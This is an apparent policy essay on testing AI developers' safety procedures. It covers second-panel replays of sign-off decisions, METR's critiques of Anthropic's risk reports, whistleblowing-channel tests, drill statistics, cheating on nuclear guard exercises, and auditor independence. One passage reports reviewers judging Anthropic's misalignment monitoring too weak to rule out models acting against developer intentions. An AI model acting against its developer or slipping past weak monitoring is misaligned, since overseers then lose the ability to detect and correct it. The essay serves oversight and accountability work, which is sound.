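Planted errors show whether reviewers notice faults, but not whether another group would reach the same decision. Controllers can test this by giving a second panel the documents from a past decision, without the outcome, and asking for a recommendation. If the panels disagree, the original decision may have depended on who was on the panel.

Experts disagree more often than outsiders might expect. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, gave 166 papers to two committees, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Safety reviewers would probably disagree a little less often, because a conference has limited space and has to reject many papers that are nearly good enough. But the most difficult safety decisions are close in the same way.

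In a replay, the second panel must not know what happened next, which is difficult in a company where everyone knows which models it released. New employees and people from distant teams would be the best choices. The controllers should also include at least one real or constructed case in which the right decision was to refuse sign-off, because two panels could both approve a harmless model without reading the documents.

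METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest published examples of replays. In each review, outsiders read Anthropic's argument and decided whether they would have reached the same conclusion. So far they have mostly agreed with the conclusions but disagreed with how Anthropic reached them.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

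METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, which is the kind of fault a controller might plant. The review also found that "unlikely" meant a chance below 50%, so people who estimated 45% and 1% would have given the same answer. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level. Anthropic also followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so any changes were likely to be toward lower risk.

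METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision. Anthropic was expected to correct the description of the survey, but METR published its findings in May, long after the model's release.

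Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions. In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

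This is a serious criticism of the sign-off, even though the reviewers accepted its conclusion. If the risk is low only because the models have limited abilities, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve, and the company may not notice. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

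METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covered the risk from AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic and METR may still disagree about the July models. A second panel inside Anthropic might have raised the same doubt before the August report came out, when the company could have addressed it in the text.

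### Adding a deadline

Reviewers may do much worse just before a launch than in a quiet week. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

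To measure the effect of pressure, controllers can give the same mock report to two similar panels. One panel has two weeks to review it, while the other has until the next evening and gets a call during the review from the head of product, who asks whether anything would really stop the release. The controllers then compare how many faults each panel found, how many it wrote down, and what it recommended.

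The last two measures matter because a deadline can affect people in different ways. If the hurried panel finds fewer faults, it needed more time. If it finds just as many but describes them as minor, it probably had enough time to read the report but not enough support to object, so another week wouldn't help much.

A single comparison will prove little, because if one panel finds six of ten faults and the other finds four, the difference could easily be chance. With about a hundred planted faults for each condition, spread over several reports and panels, the same gap in detection rates would be hard to attribute to chance. A developer that releases models every few weeks could collect that many within a year or two if it kept its method the same.

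A mock deadline is also weaker than a real one, since nobody loses a bonus or lets down a colleague by delaying an invented release. If the panels do equally well, that doesn't show that the company's reviewers can resist pressure. But if the hurried panel does much worse even when nothing is at stake, the company has good reason to set a minimum review time.

### Does planting errors damage trust?

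Safety reviewers depend on the people who write the reports, who are often their friends and will write the next report too. If reviewers learn that colleagues have been planting false figures in reports, they may feel humiliated, waste time on suspicion, or stop believing correct results. The people writing the reports could be harmed too. An engineer who makes a real mistake might be tempted to say it was planted.

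Most of this damage comes from secrecy about the practice rather than from the errors themselves. Airports routinely insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. The screeners know this happens, and the machine shows them immediately whether an image was fake. A developer could announce that reviewers will see a few mock reports each year, without saying which. Controllers would plant the errors, so no reviewer would have to wonder whether a colleague had lied, and the sealed list would settle any dispute about which mistakes were real. The rules for explaining an unannounced drill and leaving out names also apply here.

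Announcing the practice may not spoil the test. Godlee and her colleagues didn't tell one group of reviewers that they were taking part in a study, and that group did no better or worse than the others. But a developer's reviewers would know to expect planted errors, not just that they were being studied, so they might still become more careful for a while. That would be welcome, though it would make the score less reliable.

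Planted errors could make criticism easier. At present, a junior reviewer who questions a senior scientist's figures is suggesting that the scientist made a mistake. If any report might be a mock one, the same question could be about an error planted for the reviewer to find. This is a guess, and planted errors wouldn't have this effect in a company where managers used the scores to decide who to promote.

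A developer that still finds planting errors too unpleasant can get a rougher estimate without deceiving anyone. Two reviewers read the same real report separately. Suppose the first finds eight faults, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first one found, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer's six faults are half of the total, which would be twelve. Together the reviewers found ten, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, and neither can find a fault that appears only in logs they haven't seen.

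## How can a whistleblowing channel be tested?

An engineer who learns that the company skipped a required evaluation can usually tell a manager. If the manager gave the order to skip it, the engineer needs a whistleblowing channel. A company cannot easily tell whether its channel works, because serious reports are rare and people who give up on reporting seldom say so. Exercise controllers can find some of the channel's faults by submitting an invented report and following what happens to it.

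### What developers offer

The most detailed published policy is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees, interns and contractors. They can raise concerns with a manager or with the Compliance, Legal, personnel or security teams. They can also use the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them. Staff may go to a regulator at any time without telling OpenAI.

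OpenAI handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks that the team taking the case has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Compliance may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and sets no deadline for it.

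OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a skipped evaluation could count as either. Whether the engineer gets an investigation and a deadline may therefore depend on whether the report says somebody skipped the evaluation on purpose. The engineer may not know if it was deliberate.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and unpublished policies cover other wrongdoing. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes the process. Anonymous reports go through an outside hotline company, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the scaling policy. Reports about that officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president.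 But a report of a skipped evaluation might not name anyone, and it would then go to the officer, whose job includes making sure the company follows the scaling policy. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

Other developers publish less, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compared nine companies in July. Google describes its reporting channels and forbids retaliation in its code of conduct, but has no public whistleblowing policy. Meta gives its policy to staff but doesn't publish it, and at the time was writing a procedure under which reports about AI risks would reach its Chief AI Officer. xAI described its protections privately to the institute in 2025. Alibaba's staff can report concerns to a compliance officer. Mistral says it has a policy and an anonymous channel.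 The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

### Scoring the written policies

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 other signatories asked developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, which only OpenAI had done. One company, which AIWI didn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic published its policy that December. A year after the campaign began, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two developers that had published theirs.

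The Future of Life Institute also scores the policies out of 10, using 29 criteria that it drew mostly from international standards. Scores at the leading companies rose sharply in a year:

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The earlier figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Some of the improvement is real, since Anthropic and OpenAI published better documents. But Google improved the most, even though it published no policy, because the institute also counts companies' survey answers. xAI was among the four companies that didn't answer the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

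Careful readers can also disagree about the same policy. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a mostly favourable review, found no commitment in the policy to a separate process for reports that accuse senior leaders. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Submitting a test report that accuses an executive would be a better way to learn who is right than reading the policy.

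All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their channels work, and zero for getting an outsider to certify them.

### What the law requires

SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation, brief its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused of wrongdoing, and remind staff of their rights every year. AIWI noted that OpenAI doesn't promise these updates, briefings or reminders in its policy, though it may provide them anyway.

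The law forbids retaliation against these employees, whether they report to the authorities or to someone at the company with the power to act. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The protection is strong, but it covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor who checks logs may not qualify. Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from January 2027.

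The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it lets each country decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

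Like SB 53, the directive doesn't require a company to test whether its channel works.

### Test reports to 250 companies

The best evidence on how whistleblowing channels perform comes from ordinary American companies. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent four invented inquiries to the hotlines of nearly 250 firms and found that a fifth had at least one obstacle to reporting. About 10% of firms didn't respond in time.

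Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, gives more detail in an earlier version of the paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018). He chose the firms at random from 685 large and medium-sized companies. One inquiry was about whether a city councillor who might later vote on the company's building plans could use the company's car park for a child's school. The others concerned invoices that staff were holding back, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave a client's account to the people who drank with the client. Soltes sent the inquiries in random order over two months, by web form or email, and checked for a reply about two weeks after each one.

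Soltes found 12 kinds of obstacle, including dead phone lines, bouncing emails and links to the wrong page. One firm's "anonymous" email line accepted messages only from identifiable company addresses. At another, the employee who answered the hotline said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. The true share of firms with obstacles may be higher than a fifth, because 19 firms kept their contact details behind a login and he couldn't test them.

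Soltes also found that 13% of firms discouraged anonymous reports, and that firms with more recent legal violations were more likely to do so. These firms may have wanted fuller reports, which are easier to investigate. It is still worrying that firms with more to find out were more likely to make reporting less comfortable.

Prompt answers weren't always good. Forty-six firms gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Two firms told the person worried about the invoices to raise it with the personnel department.

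The study couldn't show whether firms investigate well, because Soltes asked questions instead of making accusations and didn't reply when firms asked for more information. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT who discovered that callers had reported the same theft scheme more than seven times over two years without an adequate investigation. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000, but it grew to more than $100,000. A test that ended at the first reply could have missed this failure and rated the hotline well.

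Soltes suspects that hotlines usually start out working and then deteriorate because nobody checks them. Hiring a specialist company to run the hotline doesn't prevent this. Two such companies, one of them NAVEX, ran more than 90% of the web forms in the sample, and many of the faults arose because client firms published the wrong link.

He recommended that prosecutors call a company's hotline themselves before giving the company credit for it. In 2020 the US Department of Justice added a milder version to its guidance, telling prosecutors to ask whether a company tests its hotline, for example by tracking a report from start to finish. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment on this scale, and nobody has published one on AI developers.

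### What to test

A report can fail at any of seven points, and a different test suits each.

| Question | How to test it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff find the channel? | Ask 50 randomly chosen employees and contractors to find it, and time them | Anyone takes more than five minutes or needs a login they don't have |
| Does the report arrive? | Send a report by every route | It doesn't appear in the case log |
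| Does the channel protect the reporter's identity? | Have an outside specialist inspect what a volunteer's report reveals | A handler could see a name, phone number or device address |
| Who reads it? | Check who opened the file | Anyone without a reason to see it did |
| Does the company handle a conflict of interest? | Accuse someone who would normally receive reports | That person can open the report |
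| Does an answer come in time? | Time the first reply from a person | The company misses its own deadline |
| Does anything change? | Plant a record that an investigator ought to check | Handlers close the case without looking at it |

Identity protection is the hardest part to test well, because the contents of a report can reveal its sender even when the channel has no technical fault. If only three people knew that the company had skipped an evaluation, the accused manager can guess who reported it. The specialist should read the report as that manager would, and check whether the reporting form warns people about details that could identify them.

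### A worked example

Suppose Dunmore, the invented developer, promises to acknowledge every report within two working days, keep it from anyone accused in it, and give an update within 30 days. The controllers want to know what would happen if someone reported a skipped evaluation.

An outside law firm runs the test. The testers put decoy entries in Dunmore's evaluation records, each for an invented model update that lacks a required biology result, so an investigator who looks will find a gap to ask about. Apart from the firm's two lawyers, only three people know about the test: the chair of the board's audit committee, who approved it; the head of evaluations, who has agreed to be the accused; and an engineer, who will take one report to a manager. The engineer carries a letter from the chair authorizing the false report, because a policy like OpenAI's doesn't protect people who knowingly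 make one.

The firm sends four reports six weeks apart, each about a different decoy, because four reports of the same missing result would seem to come from four witnesses. The results below are invented.

| Route | Who should handle it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's manager | The manager, who must pass it to Compliance | The manager was sympathetic, promised to ask around, and told nobody |
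| Compliance inbox | A compliance officer | The officer replied the next day, then closed the case on day nine as a business decision, without opening the evaluation record |
| Anonymous web form, accusing the head of evaluations | A compliance officer, with the head of evaluations shut out | The software sent a copy to the head of evaluations, who receives everything tagged "evaluations" |
| Anonymous phone line | A hotline operator, then an investigator | The report arrived on day four with the model's name misspelled, but the investigator asked good questions and found the gap on day 12 |

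The web form's fault is the most dangerous, since it would have delivered a real complaint to the person accused, but it is also the easiest to fix. The manager's failure is harder to fix because any policy that lets staff report to their managers depends on hundreds of people handling those reports properly. Dunmore could require managers to log such conversations, though some managers would then discourage staff from starting them.

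The law firm ends each test after 30 days, or earlier if:

- an investigator wants to question, or search the files of, anyone who hasn't agreed to take part;
- anyone tries to identify the reporter;
- anyone is about to delay a real release or contact a regulator;
- investigators have spent eight hours on the case, or need the time for a real one.

If the investigator was doing the right thing when the test ended, the firm records a success. It tells the audit committee's chair directly about any attempt to identify the reporter. The firm never sends invented reports to government hotlines, because doing so would waste public officials' time and might be a crime. It only checks that the numbers and links Dunmore gives for those hotlines are correct.

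### Is it right to send invented reports?

A false report most obviously harms the people it accuses. Even after an investigator clears them, colleagues may remember the suspicion and the file may survive. Dunmore avoids this by accusing only a volunteer and deleting the records afterwards. Accusing an invented employee would also work if the investigator couldn't immediately look up the name.

Invented reports also waste investigators' time, though four reports a year, with a limit of eight hours each, would take at most 32 hours. Lawyers at Soltes's university worried that a firm might spend money because of a false statement, so he used words like "suppose" and asked about things that might happen. He also agreed not to name the firms. A company testing itself can consent to a realistic false allegation, but its investigators still haven't agreed to be deceived.

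Staff may also see the test as a trap, and they will stop using the channel if they think management plants reports to find out who is disloyal. The company should therefore test only the people who handle reports, not those who might make them. It should promise in writing that no test will try to identify a reporter, and have an outside operator run the tests so that managers never control them. It should follow the rules for unannounced drills on warning staff in advance and explaining each test afterwards, and publish the results to all staff once a year. The operator should lodge a sealed copy of every invented report beforehand, so that executives can't dismiss an inconvenient real report as a test.

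The strongest remaining objection, which also applies to drills, is that handlers may mistake a real report for a test. Suppose a developer receives ten serious safety reports a year and the controllers add four invented ones. Any given report then has a 29% chance of being invented, so a handler who wants to believe that nothing is wrong has a plausible excuse to do so. With one test a year, the chance falls to 9%. Telling handlers to treat every report as real helps, but it can't remove the doubt.

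Passing a test could also harm employees if the company advertises its channel as tested and they take this to mean safe. AIWI advises people at AI companies to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally, and the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises against using internal channels. A company should tell staff exactly what it tested, and that it didn't test whether employees who use the channel keep their jobs.

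These objections are a good reason to begin with tests that deceive nobody. Soltes checked phone lines by asking whether he could make an anonymous report and then saying he would call back. He checked web forms by following the links. A dummy report labelled as a test can show who receives copies, and would have exposed the problem with Dunmore's web form. Only tests of human judgement, such as whether a manager passes a report on or an investigator opens the record, need an invented allegation. A developer could run the honest tests every few months and an invented report once a year.

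### Would frightened employees use it?

A test report cannot show whether employees with real concerns would use the channel, because the test reporter has nothing to lose. Dunmore's engineer has a letter from the board, while an engineer with a real concern has a mortgage, shares in the company and a manager who may guess who complained.

A hotline could pass every technical test and still be one that staff avoid, because even sensible improvements can put people off. Many companies hire an outside firm to run the hotline since that seems more independent, but research described in a Journal of Accountancy article found that some ways of setting up reporting programmes make employees less willing to report fraud.

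An employee deciding whether to report will probably give more weight to how companies have treated former staff than to a written policy. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees agree not to criticize it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Meta's written policy scores reasonably well, but the company obtained a ruling that stops a former director from promoting a critical memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

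Some statistics on retaliation make reporting internally look riskier than it is. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first. Soltes cites an SEC figure that 83% of people who used its hotline had already raised the matter at work. Reporting internally may still be riskier than going straight to the regulator, since a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about.

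Surveys can reach people who never reported anything. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute recommends an anonymous survey, with a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could meet that target even if most of the people who run the evaluations disagreed, so it should look at the safety teams' results separately.

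A more useful question is whether the employee saw a safety problem in the past year and decided not to report it. People may be afraid to answer that honestly too, but an old survey method can protect them. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. One person's "yes" therefore doesn't prove that they kept quiet about a problem. If 240 of 400 employees say yes, about 200 did so because of the coin. The other 40 came from the roughly 200 who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff kept quiet about a problem. The coin flips make this estimate less precise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

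The company should also survey former employees, because some of the most frightened employees may have left. It would first have to release them in writing from any agreement not to criticize the company.

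## What does a passed exercise prove, and who should run it?

A procedure that fails more often than it succeeds could still pass three annual staff drills in a row, though a developer with that record would probably conclude that the procedure works.

If a procedure fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which n straight passes would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large. After three passed drills, the limit is 63%, because a procedure that works only 37% of the time still passes three in a row about one time in twenty.

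| Trials, all passed | Failure rate the trials can't rule out | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | A yearly drill for three years |
| 12 | 22% | A monthly drill for a year |
| 20 | 14% | A monthly drill for 20 months |
| 59 | 5% | A weekly test for almost 14 months |
| 299 | 1% | A daily test for about ten months |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials, where doctors may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because none of the first few patients was harmed. In the paper's example, if seven cancer patients in a row keep their hearing, the doctors can be 90% confident only that fewer than 31% of patients would lose it.

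A developer won't hold 59 company-wide exercises, but it can easily make 59 calls to its help desk or page its on-call staff every week. It still needs an occasional full exercise, because warnings often get lost between steps that work well separately.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, and three passes are still some evidence that a company is good. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind about an AI model, and the same reasoning applies to companies. If good companies fail a certain drill 10% of the time and bad ones fail it half the time, a good company will pass three in a row 73% of the time and a bad one about 13%. Three passes therefore multiply the odds that a company is good by nearly six. One failure divides those odds by five, which almost cancels the three passes.

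If the drill is so easy that good companies pass it 99% of the time and bad ones 95%, three passes raise the odds that a company is good by only 13%. A very hard test has the same problem. Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds against nearly everyone reveals little about who is safe. Exercise designers should therefore look for scenarios that a well-run company would usually handle and a badly run one usually wouldn't.

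### Why the true figure may be worse

Drills at one company are rarely independent. Suppose a developer has sixty on-call engineers, but the same four are on duty for all twenty of its drills. If each engineer handles alerts either consistently well or consistently badly, the company has tested only four engineers, and about half of the sixty could still be unreliable. Staff who learn to recognize drills cause a similar problem, because further drills mostly show how they behave when they know it's a drill.

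Results also go out of date. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording the exact set-up that produced each piece of evidence, what the evidence depends on and when it expires, so that a change cancels only the results that relied on whatever changed. A drill's result would lapse, for example, when the company replaced the paging system it relied on. Srivastava designed the method for AI systems and hasn't tested whether it improves decisions. It would suit AI developers, though, because they change so quickly that a company may be rather different from one yearly drill to the next.

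The figure is even more optimistic if the adversary adapts. Suppose one of a help desk's twenty operators gives a login to anyone who sounds upset. A tester who calls at random reaches that operator 5% of the time, but a thief can call a few times, notice who is helpful, and wait for that person's next shift.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this argument about terrorism. In one example, an attacker has two possible plans, and the defender thinks one is twice as likely to succeed as the other. Defending only against the more promising plan saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defences saves 576,000, because the attacker can find out that the first plan would fail and switch to the second. A red team should likewise sometimes use a route that the company's risk assessment ranks third.

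### The mock attacks at Y-12

All of this assumes that the test was honest. On 26 June 2003, guards fought off four mock attacks on Y-12, a complex in Tennessee that makes nuclear weapons parts and stores enriched uranium. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of the four. The site's manager was suspicious and started an inquiry. Two guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The inspectors called the results tainted and said nobody should rely on them.

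The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. These witnesses said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and had replaced weaker guards with better-prepared ones. They also said some guards had disabled the laser equipment that registers hits by putting the batteries in backwards or covering the sensors with mud or Vaseline. The inspectors found the testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and the two employees accused of involvement denied it.

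Wackenhut, which employed the guards, had helped plan the tests they took. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* quotes a Wackenhut executive as saying that nothing improper had happened, and that nobody would have made an issue of it if the guards had lost. The second point is probably true, because organizations tend to investigate failures and accept passes.

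The problem recurred in 2012, when the Energy Department's Office of Health, Safety and Security tested the knowledge of guards at Y-12 after a security breach there in July (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, 2012). The inspector general found that copies of the questions had circulated widely among the guards beforehand, the Associated Press (2012) reported. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* reports that, in the same period, examiners told the energy secretary's guards when their tests would be, coached them on the answers, and passed them on sections they hadn't completed.

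At an AI developer, the cheating would probably be milder. A controller might hint to a friend that the drill is on Thursday, or someone might arrange for the best engineer to be on call. The Y-12 manager became suspicious only because there was a prediction to compare with the result. Exercise controllers can do the same with little effort by writing down beforehand how they expect a drill to go and investigating a surprising pass as carefully as a failure.

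### Bosses who want the defenders to win

A company can also spoil an exercise without breaking any rules. *Organization Matters*, by Ren and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 people in China, who gave examples of resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" weakening red teams. They worked at technology companies and universities and on government projects. The researchers recruited them through social networks and then through interviewees' contacts.

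People resisted red teaming mostly because of its timing. Eleven interviewees said it began only after the software was built, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win. Another had broken into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The leaders first thought the team's invented disaster reports might make good publicity, then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The fault was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it.

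Inertia affected in-house testers who knew the developers well. They knew how the model had been trained, so they tended to look for flaws where the developers expected them. Mediocracy meant doing only what a regulator would check. One team tested a chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer elsewhere said their company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, so that regulators would notice another company instead.

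These red teamers tested models and products rather than company procedures. Red teamers also have reasons to blame their managers, and recruiting through contacts may have brought in people with similar complaints. But the pressure is likely to be greater in an organizational exercise, because the executive who can stop it may be the person whose decisions it tests. Even the American military ended up scripting its own side's victory in Millennium Challenge 2002, although a retired general led the opposing force.

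### Who should run the exercise?

| Who runs it | Access | Independence | Skill | Secrecy | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Best: knows the systems and the people | Weakest: may share a boss with those it tests | Strong on the company, often weaker on attacks | Good, though colleagues talk | Whatever the board lends it |
| Hired security firm | Whatever the contract allows | Limited: wants repeat business | Strong on break-ins, weaker on safety decisions | Practised, but its files are another target | None |
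| Peer developer | Poor: nobody shows a rival everything | Mixed: owes the managers nothing, but competes with them | Strongest on how AI companies work | Poor: the findings would help a competitor | None |
| Independent evaluator | Good while the company cooperates | Good if its money comes from elsewhere | Strong on models and safety arguments | Reasonable, though a small group may have weak security | Publicity, if the contract permits it |
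| Government institute | Potentially full, if a law grants it | Independent of the company, though not of politics | Varies by country | Can use staff with security clearance | Potentially the strongest, if a law grants it |

Peer testing has some precedent. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants through a shared institute since shortly after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But nuclear operators don't compete on secret techniques, and a developer can share a public model with a rival much more easily than a list of people who can access the weights.

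Independent evaluators may be the best choice for testing senior people's decisions, but a company that invites them can decide what they examine. METR needed Anthropic's permission to read withheld parts of its risk reports. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's July incident studied how the models behaved but did not examine why staff let a run continue.

A combination would work better than any one of these. An internal team can run the small, frequent tests, and a hired firm can attack the protections around the weights. An independent evaluator should run any exercise that tests executives and report directly to the board. A regulator should be able to read the findings and ask about overdue repairs, as financial regulators already do with banks.

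*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to keep such outsiders honest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and the industry would have to wait before starting their new job. The waiting period would make hiring harder at first, because so few people understand both AI development and auditing.

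The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole organization, including how it makes safety decisions, and proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels. Some of the paper's many contributors work at organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work from such a system. That is a reason to check the proposals carefully, though most of them would restrict auditors as well as developers.

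### What the Illinois audits can do

California and New York have no equivalent of the Illinois audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both states only require large developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which governs the Illinois audits, has sensible rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted version.

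The Act's most promising provision for organizational testing requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them. The Act doesn't mention drills, but an ambitious auditor could ask to watch one to see whether those people use their authority.

The Act is weakest on follow-up after the audit. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the Act sets no deadline for making them. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may never read the most serious findings. The firm also mentions a federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", among other proposals for independent audits.

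### The minimum rules

Dunmore, the invented developer from the earlier examples, could fit its rules for exercises on one page:

1. **Authority.** The board's audit committee approves each year's programme, which covers the chief executive's decisions too. Executives can't cancel an exercise or narrow its scope.
2. **Controllers.** No more than five people know the plan, and none of them works for a team being tested. They log who learns what and when, and they test whoever is on duty. Wackenhut eventually adopted a similar rule, starting each exercise from a "snapshot" of where its guards actually were.
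3. **Limits.** Testers never touch real weights, create a real hazard, or involve employees' families or private accounts.
4. **Halt signal.** Any controller can stop the exercise, and so can any player who thinks that something real is going wrong. The controllers report every halt to the committee with the reason, so that an executive can't quietly end a test that is going badly.
5. **Protection for staff who fail.** Results stay out of performance reviews, and the report leaves out names. This protects people who make mistakes but not people who cheat.
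6. **Deadline for repair.** Each fault has an owner and a date. An executive who decides to live with a fault must sign a statement saying so.
7. **Retest.** Someone other than the person who made the repair tests it, using a different scenario. The fault stays on the committee's list until the repair passes.

The sixth rule allows for faults that aren't worth fixing. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organization doesn't have to address every risk its red team finds, but they call red teaming merely performative if nobody tracks the findings and checks the fixes. Dunmore's signed statement would record who made the decision, which might persuade some executives to fund the fixes.

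### Objections

Developers have few safety specialists, and exercises take time away from their study of models. The exercises themselves can take little time, though. Four two-hour tabletops for nine people take 72 hours a year, and a monthly two-hour drill for three people takes another 72. Planning takes much longer, perhaps 900 hours a year for someone working on it half-time, but that person needn't be a safety researcher. Fixing the problems that the exercises reveal may take more work than everything else, and no good evidence compares the value of this work with that of finding more flaws in models. A developer with only a handful of safety staff would be right to hold a short tabletop, test its help desk, and leave the twelve-week simulated attack for later.

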